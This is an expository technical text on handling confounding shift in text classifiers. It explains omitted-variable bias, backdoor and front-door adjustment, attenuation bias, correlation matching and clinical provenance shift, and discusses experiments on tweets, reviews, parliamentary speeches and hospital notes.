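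y = (β₀ + β₂δ₀) + (β₁ + β₂δ₁)x + (ε + β₂τ)

The coefficient of x should be β₁ but comes out as β₁ + β₂δ₁. The bias, β₂δ₁, is the strength of the confounder's association with the label times the strength of its association with the text.

In the smoking example, β₁ is zero because the word does not help predict smoking once gender is known. The smoking rate is 40 percentage points higher among women than among men, so β₂ is 0.4. The share of women is 60 percentage points higher among people who use the word than among people who don't, so δ₁ is 0.6. The product β₂δ₁ is 0.24, the whole difference between the plain predictions of 0.82 and 0.58.

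Including z in the regression removes the bias. When the confounder is only very weakly associated with the text, the product is close to zero and there is little bias to remove. Adjusting for z can then lower accuracy.

### Two extra features of size v

Landeiro and Culotta represent each text as a list of ones and zeros that record which words appear in it. They use logistic regression, which adds the coefficients of the words present and converts the total into a probability. To include the confounder z, they append two entries, c₀ and c₁. In training examples with z = 0, c₀ is v and c₁ is 0, and these values are swapped when z = 1. For a new text, they make a prediction with each setting and average the two, weighted by P(z).

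The Twitter data contain about 22,000 word features, so it may seem odd that two more could matter. They matter because of regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps the model from fitting noise. Training maximises

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, zᵢ) − λ_x Σ_k (θ_k^x)² − λ_z Σ_k (θ_k^z)²

where θ^x are the coefficients of the words, θ^z are those of the two confounder features, and each λ sets the strength of a penalty. When two features carry the same information, the model can divide the work between them, and the penalty favours whichever division needs the smaller coefficients.

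To see the effect of v, suppose that, in an extreme case, a word appears exactly when z = 1, and that fitting the data requires a total contribution of a from the word and the confounder feature together. With equal penalties on the two coefficients, the solution with the smallest total penalty gives the word a coefficient of a/(1 + v²). If v is 1, the word contributes half of the total. If v is 10, it contributes 1/101, or about 1%, and the confounder feature contributes the rest. Multiplying the feature by 10 has the same effect as dividing its penalty by 100.

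Engineers usually consider this effect, known as undertraining, a fault. Landeiro and Culotta give the example of an autonomous driving system trained on a road with a prominent ditch beside it. The system relied so heavily on the ditch that it learned too little from other cues, and it performed poorly on roads without one. Landeiro and Culotta induce the same effect on purpose by adding confounder features during training. These features account for the predictive power of gender, so words that merely signal gender end up with small coefficients.

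The averaging step does less than the formula suggests. In this model, the words contribute a single score s(x), and each value of z adds its own constant b_z before σ, the S-shaped logistic function, turns the total into a probability:

P_adj(y=1 | x) = Σ_z P(z) · σ(s(x) + b_z)

Every term in the sum rises with s(x), so the sum does too. The classifier's ranking of texts therefore depends only on the word coefficients. Averaging over z sets the level of the predictions, and with it the cut-off between the two labels. Any improvement in ranking must come from fitting the word coefficients with Z in the model.

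The fitted coefficients match this account's prediction. Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers to tell users in New York from users in Los Angeles, in a sample where 90% of the New Yorkers were men. They looked at the ten words that best predicted location and the ten that best predicted gender. Location words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" lost a little weight under adjustment but remained important. Words associated with women, such as "bestie", "leggings" and "makeup", moved close to zero, and more so with v = 10 than with v = 1.

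They also counted words that show Simpson's paradox, in which an association has one sign in the whole population and the opposite sign in every subgroup. A word might predict New York when they fitted the classifier to everyone, but Los Angeles when they fitted it to men and to women separately. As the link between gender and location grew stronger, the number of such words rose quickly for the standard classifier and stayed roughly constant for the adjusted one with v = 10. Adjustment therefore corrects the sign of some coefficients and shrinks others.

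The size of v makes a large difference. In Twitter experiments with a severe shift, accuracy was low for v below 0.1, then rose, and levelled off from about v = 10 at a value 15 points higher. To choose v without seeing the future data, the 2018 paper proposes a rehearsal. The researcher repeatedly draws pairs of subsets from the training data, with a different link between Y and Z in each, fits the model on one subset and scores it on the other. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of true positives found. The chosen value maximises

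mean(F1) − (1/λ) · standard deviation(F1)

A small λ favours a classifier whose score varies little from one shift to another, and a large λ favours a high average score. On Twitter, λ = 1, which balances the two, led to v = 10, while smaller values of λ led to v = 50 and larger ones to v = 5.

### When the result is a causal effect

The formula comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs. Pearl showed that it gives P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone intervenes to set x, as long as Z satisfies the back-door criterion. The criterion has two parts. Nothing in Z may be an effect of X, and holding Z fixed must block all the paths from X to Y that start with an arrow pointing into X. These "back-door" paths can create an association between X and Y even if X has no effect on Y.

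The derivation is short:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Intervening to set the text to x does not change Z, because the text does not cause Z, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Among examples with the same value of Z, the text and label are linked only by the text's effect on the label, so observing x and setting x give the same label probabilities.

Helpfulness votes on reviews can meet these conditions. The text affects the votes, and the type of product affects both. If product type is the only common cause, the formula estimates how often readers would vote "helpful" on a given text posted under a randomly drawn product type. An unrecorded common cause, such as the reviewer's reputation on the site, would leave a backdoor path open and make the estimate wrong.

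An author's location, by contrast, affects the text but is not affected by it. Living in Brooklyn leads people to write "brooklyn", but writing the word doesn't change where they live. The arrow from label to text is itself a path into X, and no choice of Z can block it. The true value of P(y | do(x)) is the overall share of New Yorkers for every possible text, so a classifier that computed it would be useless. The same is true of mentioning a lighter in the smoking example. Adding a mention to somebody's posts leaves their chance of smoking at 70%, although the adjusted formula gives 86%.

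Landeiro and Culotta attempt no causal interpretation, remarking that it would be odd to say that using a word causes someone to belong to a class. They use the formula to make predictions that control for Z. Pearl's theorem therefore doesn't justify the method on their tasks. Its justification there depends on how it changes the coefficients and whether that helps when P(Y | Z) changes.

### Texts that give the confounder away

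The formula uses P(y | x, z) for every z, including values that rarely occur with the text x. Every kind of text must therefore have a reasonable chance of occurring with every value of the confounder, a requirement statisticians call overlap.

Suppose two hospitals contribute equally to a dataset, and 1,000 notes contain a particular abbreviation, 999 from hospital A and one from hospital B. For a new note with the abbreviation, half of the adjusted prediction comes from P(y | x, z = B), even though the data contain only one such note from B. Logistic regression extrapolates by assuming that each word adds the same amount to the log-odds at both hospitals and estimating the rest from B's other notes. If doctors at A write "MS" for multiple sclerosis and doctors at B write it for morphine sulfate, the assumption is false, and there may be too few notes to reveal it.

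The correction is also largest where there is the least data to estimate it. Its size depends on P(z=1 | x) − P(z=1), which reaches its maximum when the text identifies the confounder with certainty. The training data then contain no such texts with the other value of z, so they provide no examples of what the label would be in that case.

Modern encoders are good at identifying sources. Tan and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment, "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier learned to tell which collection an image came from, and later work in which neural networks did so with high accuracy. In their own models, the vectors for texts from different sources lay apart, and training methods meant to merge them did not close the gaps. They concede that it may be impossible to separate the features of a text that indicate Y from those that go with Z.

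Overlap gets harder to achieve as the number of possible confounder values grows. Tan and colleagues give the example of a confounder with hundreds of rare medical conditions or medications, most of which appear in only a few patients. They discuss this as a problem for methods that balance data by discarding some of it, but it also affects backdoor adjustment, which needs a prediction for every text under every value of the confounder. They add that some existing methods have no natural extension to continuous confounders, such as the amount someone smokes.

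### Experiments on tweets, film reviews and speeches

Landeiro and Culotta tested the method between 2016 and 2018, before fine-tuned encoders became the usual tool, and all their classifiers used word counts. To create a confounding shift of known size, they sampled examples without replacement so that P(y=1 | z=1) equaled a chosen value b. They kept the overall shares of each label and each confounder value fixed and did not change any labels. They varied b from 0.1 to 0.9, separately for training and testing, and averaged accuracy over five random splits for each pair of values.

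They measured a shift as the correlation between Y and Z in training minus the correlation in testing. When both variables are evenly split, b = 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 and b = 0.1 to −0.8, so the shift can range from −1.6 to 1.6.

Besides plain logistic regression, they compared backdoor adjustment with three other methods:

- Balanced subsampling discards examples until all four combinations of label and confounder are equally common.
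- Matching pairs each example with one that has the same confounder value and the opposite label, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart.
- "Sum out" predicts label and confounder jointly, then adds up the probabilities over the values of the confounder.

The last of these is ordinary marginalisation. It uses the recorded confounder in training but weights by P(z | x), so its predictions still use the text as evidence about Z.

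#### Twitter users

The first task was to predict whether a Twitter user was in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta collected about 466,000 tweets with coordinates over four days in June 2015. They tried to remove bots, celebrities and marketing accounts, inferred gender from first names using US census data, and downloaded up to 3,200 tweets per user. The final dataset had 6,000 users, split evenly among the four combinations of gender and city.

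When the correlations in training and testing differed by at least 0.6, balanced subsampling and adjustment with v = 10 were the most accurate methods. They beat adjustment with v = 1 by about 15 points, plain logistic regression and matching by about 20, and sum out by up to 30. When the correlations were the same, adjustment with v = 10 was at most about 2 points less accurate than the alternatives.

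Sum out failed even though it had the same gender labels as backdoor adjustment, which shows that recording the confounder does not help if the classifier still infers it from the text. Landeiro and Culotta suggest that sum out also did poorly because estimating four joint probabilities from limited data is harder than estimating P(y | x, z) and P(z) separately. That would explain why sum out did worse than plain logistic regression, which estimates the same P(y | x).

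#### Film reviews

The second task used 50,000 IMDb reviews labelled positive or negative, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. About 18% of the films were horror, and horror accounted for 5% of the positive reviews. Adjustment was again the most robust method, but the differences were smaller because a confounder that applies to so few films has a limited effect.

Balanced subsampling, which had matched adjustment on Twitter, was about ten points less accurate than the other methods here. It cuts each of the four combinations to the size of the rarest, which discarded most of the training data. Adjustment uses every example, and this is its clearest practical advantage over balancing in these experiments.

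Landeiro and Culotta compared adjustment at v = 10 with plain logistic regression at each size of shift on both datasets. Adjustment was significantly better in 19 cases, significantly worse in 8, and not significantly different in 5. The losses came mostly where training and test data were similar, so a developer who expects no confounding shift has little reason to adjust.

#### The Canadian Parliament

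A change of government provided a natural experiment. The task was to predict whether a member was a Liberal or a Conservative from their speeches, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th. Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers on the 36th, tested them on the 39th, and then added members of the 39th to the training data a few at a time.

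At the start, every Liberal in the training data belonged to the government and every Conservative to the opposition. Because party matched governing status perfectly, the classifier could not distinguish Liberal language from the language of people defending a government. In the test data, every Liberal was in opposition and every Conservative was in government.

With five new members added, balanced subsampling beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points, although several of them trained on the whole 36th Parliament. Its definition limited it to at most eight speakers at that point, because the five new members had to fill two of the four equal groups. Adjustment overtook subsampling once there were 58 new members, and adjustment and sum out finished about 1 point ahead. Plain logistic regression and matching recovered most slowly.

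Landeiro and Culotta conclude that after a sudden and complete reversal, it may be best to discard most of the old data. Adjustment needs at least some examples that break the link between Y and Z, and can then make good use of the rest.

#### Members of Congress

They used a fourth dataset to test whether damaging shifts arise gradually without a change of government. It has 977,000 tweets by 520 members of the US Congress from January 2013 to August 2016. The label was the member's party, and the confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare. The training data came from four-week periods in late 2013 and the test data from four-week periods between 2014 and 2016, and no member appeared in both.

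The correlation between party and topic changed by between −0.1 and 0.4. Where it had not changed, plain logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.785. Where it had changed by 0.4, that score fell to 0.64, and adjustment with v = 10 scored about 8 points higher. Over all periods, adjustment improved the scores only slightly, though it also made them vary less. The adjusted classifier's performance also declined, which is unsurprising because members of Congress had up to two and a half years to take up new subjects and words.

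This dataset also violates the overlap condition. Landeiro and Culotta marked a tweet as being about healthcare if it contained a word from a list of healthcare terms, so the text completely determines Z. The adjusted formula requires a prediction for a tweet containing these terms as if it were not about healthcare, but no such tweet can exist. The method still helped, which is hard to explain if the formula is read as a causal estimate, but easy to explain if the benefit comes from moving weight off the topic words during training.

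### Clinical notes from several hospitals

Medical researchers often pool notes from several institutions because each has too few. The institutions differ in how their doctors write and in how common a diagnosis or behaviour is among their patients, so the source of a note becomes a confounder. Researchers call this confounding by provenance.

The shift can come from a change in how staff choose the notes. Tan and colleagues describe a hospital that first supplies notes selected because they were likely to mention substance abuse, then switches to notes from its normal clinical work. A classifier that recognises the hospital's style will then predict too many cases there. In their other example, a classifier looks for notes that record a conversation about a patient's goals for care near the end of life. The training notes come from palliative care specialists, who have such conversations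 constantly, and from a random sample of emergency admissions. If the specialists later start screening all patients while the other site opens a ward for intensive care planning, the classifier will predict too many of these conversations in the specialists' notes and too few at the other site.

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) introduced backdoor adjustment to this setting. The study used 4,405 notes annotated for substance abuse from the University of Washington Medical Center and MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. It tested how well classifiers performed when the data distribution changed, and concluded that backdoor adjustment can effectively counter confounding shift in such notes.

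The same research group then trained classifiers on representations from foundation models, large models pretrained on broad collections of data. These classifiers were somewhat robust to changes in provenance without any correction, and adjustment improved them considerably. The classifier receives each text as a fixed vector, much as it does with Landeiro and Culotta's word counts.

Results are worse when training also changes the encoder. The 2026 toolkit by Tan and colleagues lets researchers create a provenance shift of chosen size in a dataset and compare 19 training methods on it. They describe the link between label and source by

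log α = log [P(Y=1 | Z=1) / P(Y=1 | Z=0)]

with logarithms to base 10. In their main experiments, log α is −0.6 in training, so positive examples make up 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other. In the main test data the two figures change places, while the overall shares of each label and each source stay at one half.

They fine-tuned BERT on six datasets prepared in this way, three of them clinical notes. For backdoor adjustment, they gave the model an extra vector representing the source and averaged over sources at prediction time. They report the adjusted model's worst-group accuracy on five of the six datasets. The table compares it with two versions of standard training, one with the same default settings as the adjusted model and one with settings chosen by a search.

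| Dataset | Label | Confounder | Backdoor adjustment | Standard, default settings | Standard, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from two institutions | Drug abuse | Institution | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| MIMIC-III notes | Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Hate speech | Hateful or not | Source of the text | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of Black identity | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
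| MultiNLI | Entailment or not | Fiction or other genre | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Adjustment did better than standard training on the MIMIC-III notes and on hate speech. But on the drug abuse notes, which come from the same collection of 4,405 notes that the 2023 study used, it scored more than 30 points lower. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 0.43 over the five datasets, compared with 0.50 for standard training with either kind of setting.

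Tan and colleagues left backdoor adjustment out of their main comparison because, they say, it was not designed for encoders that change during training. They report its results only in an appendix and give no measure of variation between runs, so the individual figures should be treated with caution.

The method might fail here because it relies on a penalty on coefficients. In Landeiro and Culotta's classifier, this penalty discourages the use of gendered words once a large confounder feature is available, but the toolkit's default settings include no penalty on weights. A fine-tuned encoder can also learn to recognise the hospital from any combination of cues in a note, and adding the hospital as an input does little to prevent this. Tan and colleagues did not search over settings for this method, and doing so might have improved its results.

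Standard training also performed worse under the shift. On the datasets where Z was the source of the text, Tan and colleagues tracked worst-group accuracy throughout training, and it never came close to its level without a shift. Balancing the training data was the most reliable method in the main comparison.

Other clinical work has moved from averaging predictions to editing the weights of a trained model. DualFilter, a 2025 method in the toolkit, trains one copy of a pretrained model to predict the label and another to predict the source. It finds the weights that changed most in each copy, combines the two lists, and sets the resulting weights to zero in the label-predicting copy. On the three datasets with different sources, its worst-group accuracy averaged 0.58, versus 0.57 for standard training.

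Tan and colleagues also propose measuring the risk before a hospital uses a classifier. The developer tests it on samples with different values of α and plots worst-group accuracy against log α. On the three datasets with different sources, the points lay close to a straight line, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97. Accuracy on data like the training data was a poor predictor. The hospital can then monitor α and read the expected accuracy off the line. Monitoring α requires labels for at least some of the new notes, since α depends on how common the label is at each source.

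If the line is steep, they recommend trying methods built for this kind of shift, including backdoor adjustment. Their own runs give little support for that advice with a fully fine-tuned BERT encoder, but the earlier results support it for a regularised classifier on top of word counts or a fixed representation. They also advise testing shifts in both directions, because Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that performance patterns may vary with direction, though the toolkit's main comparison covers only one.

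## Noisy, irrelevant and unrecorded confounders

Backdoor adjustment needs the value of Z for every training text, and researchers often have only a guess at it. In the Twitter experiments, for example, Landeiro and Culotta inferred gender from first names. If the guesses contain errors, adjustment removes only part of the confounding. If Z has little influence on the text, adjusting for it can make the classifier worse. And if nobody recorded Z, the analyst has to estimate it from the texts or find a method that works without it.

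### Attenuation bias

To measure the effect of errors, Landeiro and Culotta corrupted the gender labels in the Twitter data, where the label to predict is a user's city. Gender and city were strongly correlated in the training data but only weakly in the test data. With the original gender labels, adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82. As they flipped more gender labels, F1 fell and the method lost much of its robustness. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) reported an earlier version of this experiment with a larger initial gain, from 0.79 to 0.85. In that version, the standard deviation of the F1 scores, their measure of robustness, rose from 0.028 to 0.062 when 20% of the gender labels were wrong.

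The cause is attenuation bias: random errors in a variable weaken its measured association with everything else. If both values of Z are equally common and a random share p of its labels are wrong, the measured correlation with Y is

r′ = (1 − 2p) · r

With 20% of the gender labels wrong, a true correlation of 0.8 is measured as 0.48. Training then gives the confounder features smaller coefficients, so words that only signal gender keep more of their weight. The errors also make it harder to detect which words are associated with each gender.

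In the smoking example, adjustment should give people who use the gendered word the same score as people who don't. The table shows how quickly this benefit disappears when some of the recorded genders are wrong.

| Wrong gender labels | Score with the word | Score without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
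| No adjustment | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

At an error rate of 10%, almost half of the original gap remains. The people recorded as women include some men, and the word helps distinguish those men from the women, so it still predicts smoking within the group.

### Correcting the predicted confounder

The 2017 paper proposes a correction for training data that have labels for Y but not for Z. It works as follows:

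1. Train a classifier for Z on a separate dataset. This is often easier than labelling the main one, since researchers can search for users who state their ethnicity, for example, in their profiles.
2. Use it to predict Z for every text in the main training data.
3. Measure the correlation r′ between the predictions and Y, and estimate from it the true correlation r.
4. Change some of the predictions until their correlation with Y matches the estimate.
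5. Run ordinary backdoor adjustment with the changed predictions.

Step 3 uses the formula

r̂ = r′ · √(1 + V_e / V_z)

V_e is the variance of the classifier's errors, estimated by cross-validation on the separate dataset. V_z is the variance of the true Z, estimated as the variance of the predictions minus V_e. In the paper's illustration, r′ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.75 and the true correlation is 0.8. An error rate of one in six would produce that estimate. If the predictions are evenly split, their variance is 0.25, V_e is 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.139 and V_z is 0.111, which gives a factor of 1.5. When predictions are evenly split and errors are random, the factor equals 1/(1 − 2p), where p is the error rate, so the formula exactly reverses the attenuation.

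In step 4, Landeiro and Culotta look for the assignment of Z that maximises the classifier's average confidence in the assigned values, minus the distance between r̂ and the resulting correlation. A dataset of n texts has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so they use a greedy search that goes through the texts one by one and flips a predicted value whenever this brings the correlation closer to r̂. The published procedure takes the texts in descending order of confidence, but its stated purpose of flipping likely errors first would require starting with the least confident predictions.

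They compared this method, which they call correlation matching, with discarding the training texts whose predicted gender was uncertain. Discarding also brings the correlation closer to the truth, but at a confidence threshold of 0.9 only about half of the texts remained. Correlation matching kept all the texts, and its correlation was off by at most 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the raw predictions. It also improved the gender labels. When the true correlation was 0.8, their F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.90, because city carries information about gender that the gender classifier had not used.

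The best gender classifier for the Twitter data had an F1 of 0.784. Backdoor adjustment with that classifier's raw predictions did little better than plain logistic regression. Correlation matching added 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts and came close to adjustment with the recorded genders. When Landeiro and Culotta made the gender classifier worse, the advantage shrank and then reversed. At a gender F1 of 0.645, the city classifier's scores still varied less with the correction than without it (a standard deviation of 0.054 against 0.071), but at 0.557 they varied more (0.124 against 0.072).

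The results were weaker on a second task, predicting whether 4,084 Twitter users smoked. Without a shift, correlation matching and adjustment with recorded gender were both about 5 points worse than the alternatives. A classifier had also predicted more than half of the smoking labels, but the formula treats the label Y as free of error.

The correction assumes that the gender classifier makes mistakes equally often for both values of Y. That is doubtful when it uses the same tweets as the main classifier. Suppose it treats talk about sport as a sign of a male author, and New Yorkers of both sexes tweet about sport more than people in Los Angeles do. It will then misclassify women as men more often in New York than in Los Angeles, and r′ may be higher than the true correlation. The formula can only increase r′, so it would make the overestimate worse.

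### Over-adjustment with two confounders

Even a perfectly recorded variable may not be worth adjusting for, as Landeiro and Culotta found with Yelp reviews of businesses in Scotland and Wisconsin. They classified reviews as positive or negative and varied the shift in two confounders independently. In one set of experiments, the confounders were the business's location and its category (food or not food). Adjustment improved F1 by up to 15% over logistic regression and never lowered it by more than 2%.

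In the other set, the confounders were the category and the reviewer's gender. Adjustment improved performance by up to 20% when the link between category and sentiment changed, but it did slightly worse than logistic regression when the link between gender and sentiment changed.

The difference follows from the formula for omitted-variable bias, since the bias is close to zero when the confounder is barely associated with the text. The researchers had made gender predict sentiment by choosing which reviews to include, but men and women wrote very similar reviews, and a classifier trained to guess gender from a review reached an F1 of only 0.64. Logistic regression therefore had hardly any gender bias to remove. Adjustment still added features that predicted the label in training but carried no useful information afterwards, which Landeiro and Culotta think led to overfitting. Logistic regression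 could also predict sentiment easily from other words, with an F1 of 0.95 when there was no shift.

One proposed remedy is to use knowledge of the subject to adjust only for variables that strongly affect the text. Another is to set the adjustment strength v separately for each confounder, according to how well the text predicts it. The Yelp experiments used v = 1 throughout, so they didn't test the second remedy.

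This result makes the lower limit on correlation matching less of a problem. If gender is hard to predict because the texts contain few cues to it, the main classifier can't make much use of gender either. It is more dangerous when the gender classifier does badly for lack of training data, because the main classifier may have enough data to pick up the cues that the gender classifier missed.

With several confounders, the analyst also needs the probability of each combination of values. Counting how often each combination occurs is the most accurate method if the dataset is large, but ten yes-or-no confounders have 1,024 combinations, and many will never occur. Landeiro and Culotta's software can instead treat the confounders as independent and multiply their probabilities, or model them in pairs. They counted combinations for the two Yelp confounders.

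### Learning the confounder from the texts

Correlation matching requires the analyst to know what Z is and to have some examples of it. More recent methods try to discover the confounders. A typical design splits each text's vector into two parts, treats one as biased, groups the biased parts into clusters, and averages the predictions over the clusters, treating each cluster as a value of Z.

*Learning Causally Disentangled Representations for Fair Personality Detection* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) presents such a method. Its classifier predicts personality traits from a person's posts, and it treats attributes such as age, gender and cultural background as confounders. People rarely disclose all of these, and researchers can't list every attribute that might matter. To motivate the method, Zhu, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on data with a 5:1 gender imbalance and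 on balanced data. Its false positive rate for introversion and extraversion was 68% with the imbalance and 48% without it.

The method starts with a vector u from BERT. Two small networks turn it into a "causal" vector e_c and a "biased" vector e_b. No label says which features are biased, so the method relies on an earlier finding that networks learn biased features sooner than the intended ones. It trains e_b to predict the trait with a loss that favours easy examples:

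loss = (1 − p^q) / q

p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, each example's influence on training is multiplied by p^q. If q is 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.93, while one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.20. The network for e_b therefore mainly learns whatever is easiest.

A penalty on (e_c · e_b)² pushes the two vectors to be orthogonal, and a third network, f_r, has to reconstruct u from the pair so that they don't lose information. The method then applies K-means clustering to the biased vectors and uses the K cluster centres c₁ to c_K, which the paper calls prototypes, in place of the values of Z:

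prediction = (1/K) Σ_k f_d(f_r(e_c, c_k))

where f_d is the final classifier. K is 64 or 128, depending on the dataset. Backdoor adjustment would weight each value by how common it is, P(c), but this formula gives a cluster of ten users the same weight as a cluster of a thousand.

The method had average F1 scores of 73.9, 64.1 and 60.7 on three datasets, compared with 66.2, 56.5 and 57.1 for fine-tuned BERT. When Zhu and colleagues changed the classifier's input, the F1 scores on the two larger datasets were as follows.

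| Input to the classifier | Kaggle (8,675 forum users) | Pandora (9,067 Reddit users) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal vector, averaged over clusters | 73.9 | 64.1 |
| Causal vector alone | 68.1 | 59.3 |
| Original vector | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Biased vector alone | 65.6 | 54.9 |

The biased vector's score, in the last row, is within a point of the original vector's, so the biased vector predicts personality almost as well as everything BERT extracted. Zhu and colleagues take the low score as a sign that the biased vector isolates hidden confounders, but the result would be just as expected if the vector contained genuine signs of personality.

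Zhu and colleagues divided each dataset at random, so any link between age and personality was the same in the training and test data. Removing a confounder's influence should not help much under those conditions, because the confounder still predicts the label. The gain of almost six points from averaging therefore suggests that averaging also helps in some other way, perhaps by reducing overfitting. Tests across datasets are more relevant. The method scored 59.8 when trained on Kaggle and tested on Pandora, compared with 55.2 for a rival that models the structure of a user's posts. In the other direction, the scores were 55.9 and 51.7. Neither comparison includes the same network without clustering, so they don't isolate the effect of the adjustment.

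### What makes a cluster a confounder?

Nothing in the training objective guarantees that a cluster represents a confounder. The objective selects features that are easy to learn and can be separated from the rest. Negation in MultiNLI is easy to learn and spurious, but "excellent" in a film review is just as easy to learn, and a sentiment classifier should use it. Zhu and colleagues, in one example, treat clear and logical writing as a shortcut that reflects the writer's education. But among other traits, they predict whether a person prefers thinking or feeling, and such writing could well be evidence of that.

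Pandora records its users' age, gender and location, so the researchers could have checked whether the clusters correspond to these attributes, but they report no such comparison. They do show that random vectors work worse than the learned clusters, so the clusters contain useful information, which could be about either the author's background or personality.

Clustering also conflicts with the overlap condition for backdoor adjustment, because the method computes the cluster from the text, so the same text never appears in more than one cluster. When the method combines a user's causal vector with 64 cluster centres, it mostly creates combinations that no real user produced, so the predictions depend on how the network extrapolates.

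Using recorded groups avoids part of this problem. In *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use training reviews labelled by domain, such as books or kitchen appliances, and want a classifier that works in a domain absent from the training data. Their example is the word "hot", which is praise for a bestselling book but a complaint about a computer processor.

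They divide BERT's vector into a domain-specific part, trained to identify the domain, and an invariant part m. Instead of clusters, the model learns a vector for each recorded domain d. It makes one prediction from m alone and another by combining m with each domain vector in turn and averaging the results. A penalty pushes the two predictions together, because they should agree if m is independent of the domain:

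P(y | do(m)) = Σ_d P(y | m, d) · P(d) = P(y | m)

The final classifier uses the sum of the two parts, since domain-specific words also carry sentiment. Wang and colleagues trained it on reviews of three kinds of Amazon product and tested it on reviews of a fourth. Average accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 89.5% for standard training and 89.9% for the best of the other methods. On airline, restaurant, film and product reviews, it was 90.0%, against 88.2% for standard training.

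The penalty does not guarantee an invariant representation, because Wang and colleagues prove only that the predictions agree if m is independent of the domain. The predictions also agree if m contains information about the domain but the domain makes no difference to sentiment once m is known. In the Amazon experiments, the component with the penalty added only about 0.1 points to standard training when used alone, and most of the improvement appeared when Wang and colleagues combined it with the domain-specific component.

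These datasets also contain no confounding shift. Every domain has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, so the domain alone doesn't help predict the label. The vocabulary and the meanings of some words change in a new domain. The results are evidence that the method transfers to new domains, but they don't show what would happen if, for example, most book reviews were positive in training and negative later.

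### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment, which also comes from Pearl, needs no values of the confounder at all. It requires an observed variable M that carries the whole effect of X on Y. The graph is X → M → Y, with an unobserved U that influences both X and Y. Three conditions must hold:

- Every directed path from X to Y goes through M.
- No open backdoor path connects X and M.
- X blocks every backdoor path between M and Y.

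The derivation finds the effect of X on M and the effect of M on Y, then combines them. The only backdoor path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M. As *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) points out, Y is a collider on this path and blocks it. Observing x is therefore as good as setting it:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

The link from M to Y does need an adjustment. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020), which applies the method to models whose original training data are no longer available, traces the problem to the path M ← X ← U → Y. Holding X fixed blocks this path, so X can play the part that Z plays in backdoor adjustment:

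P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′)

The symbol x′ stands for every value X can take, as opposed to the particular x whose effect is in question. Because X affects Y only through M, the two results combine to give

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′)

U does not appear in the formula. To see it at work, suppose that half the reviews on a site are detailed and half are short, and that a survey records whether each reader found the answer to a question they had. They do so with 80% of detailed reviews and 20% of short ones. Well-known reviewers write more detailed reviews and also attract more "helpful" votes, but nobody recorded who is well known. The votes are as follows:

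| Share of readers who vote "helpful" | Found an answer | Found no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed review | 80% | 50% |
| Short review | 50% | 20% |

Overall, 74% of readers vote for detailed reviews and 26% for short ones, a difference of 48 points. Averaged over the two kinds of review, the share who vote for a review is 65% among readers who found an answer and 35% among those who didn't. The front-door formula then gives 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59% for a detailed review and 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 35% = 41% for a short one. The detail itself therefore accounts for 18 points of the difference, and the reviewers' reputation for the other 30.

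The result is correct only if detail affects votes solely by helping readers find answers, and if a reviewer's reputation does not affect whether readers find those answers. If readers also reward effort for its own sake, M captures only part of the effect.

Text classification rarely comes with such a survey, so researchers have looked for M inside the model. *Causal Prompting* (2024) uses as M the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Its graph satisfies the conditions by omitting any confounder that affects the reasoning. The model can also read the prompt when it writes the answer, so a cue in the prompt may influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) relaxes the conditions by also holding fixed a set of observed variables W, in this case external knowledge. This allows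 confounders of the reasoning, provided that W and the question block their paths.

### Frozen and fine-tuned representations

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, apply front-door adjustment to an ordinary BERT classifier, using a method they first described in 2024. It compares two vectors for the same text, R₀ from a frozen pre-trained BERT and R₁ from a copy fine-tuned on the labelled data. The method needs no record of the confounder and no data from a second source.

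They assume that the text breaks down as follows:

- C is a stable component that influences both R₀ and R₁ and is the only direct cause of the label among the features of the text.
- S₀ and S₁ are spurious components. S₀ affects only R₀, and S₁ affects only R₁.
- Φ stands for low-level features of the text, which affect the label only through C.

Yu and colleagues also assume that C, S₀ and S₁ are independent of one another and that a shift in the data changes only S₁. Under these assumptions, anything the two vectors share must come from C. In front-door terms, Φ takes the place of X and C that of M, while an unobserved confounder may link Φ to the label. They present this graph as a guide to designing the training objective and do not claim that language literally works this way.

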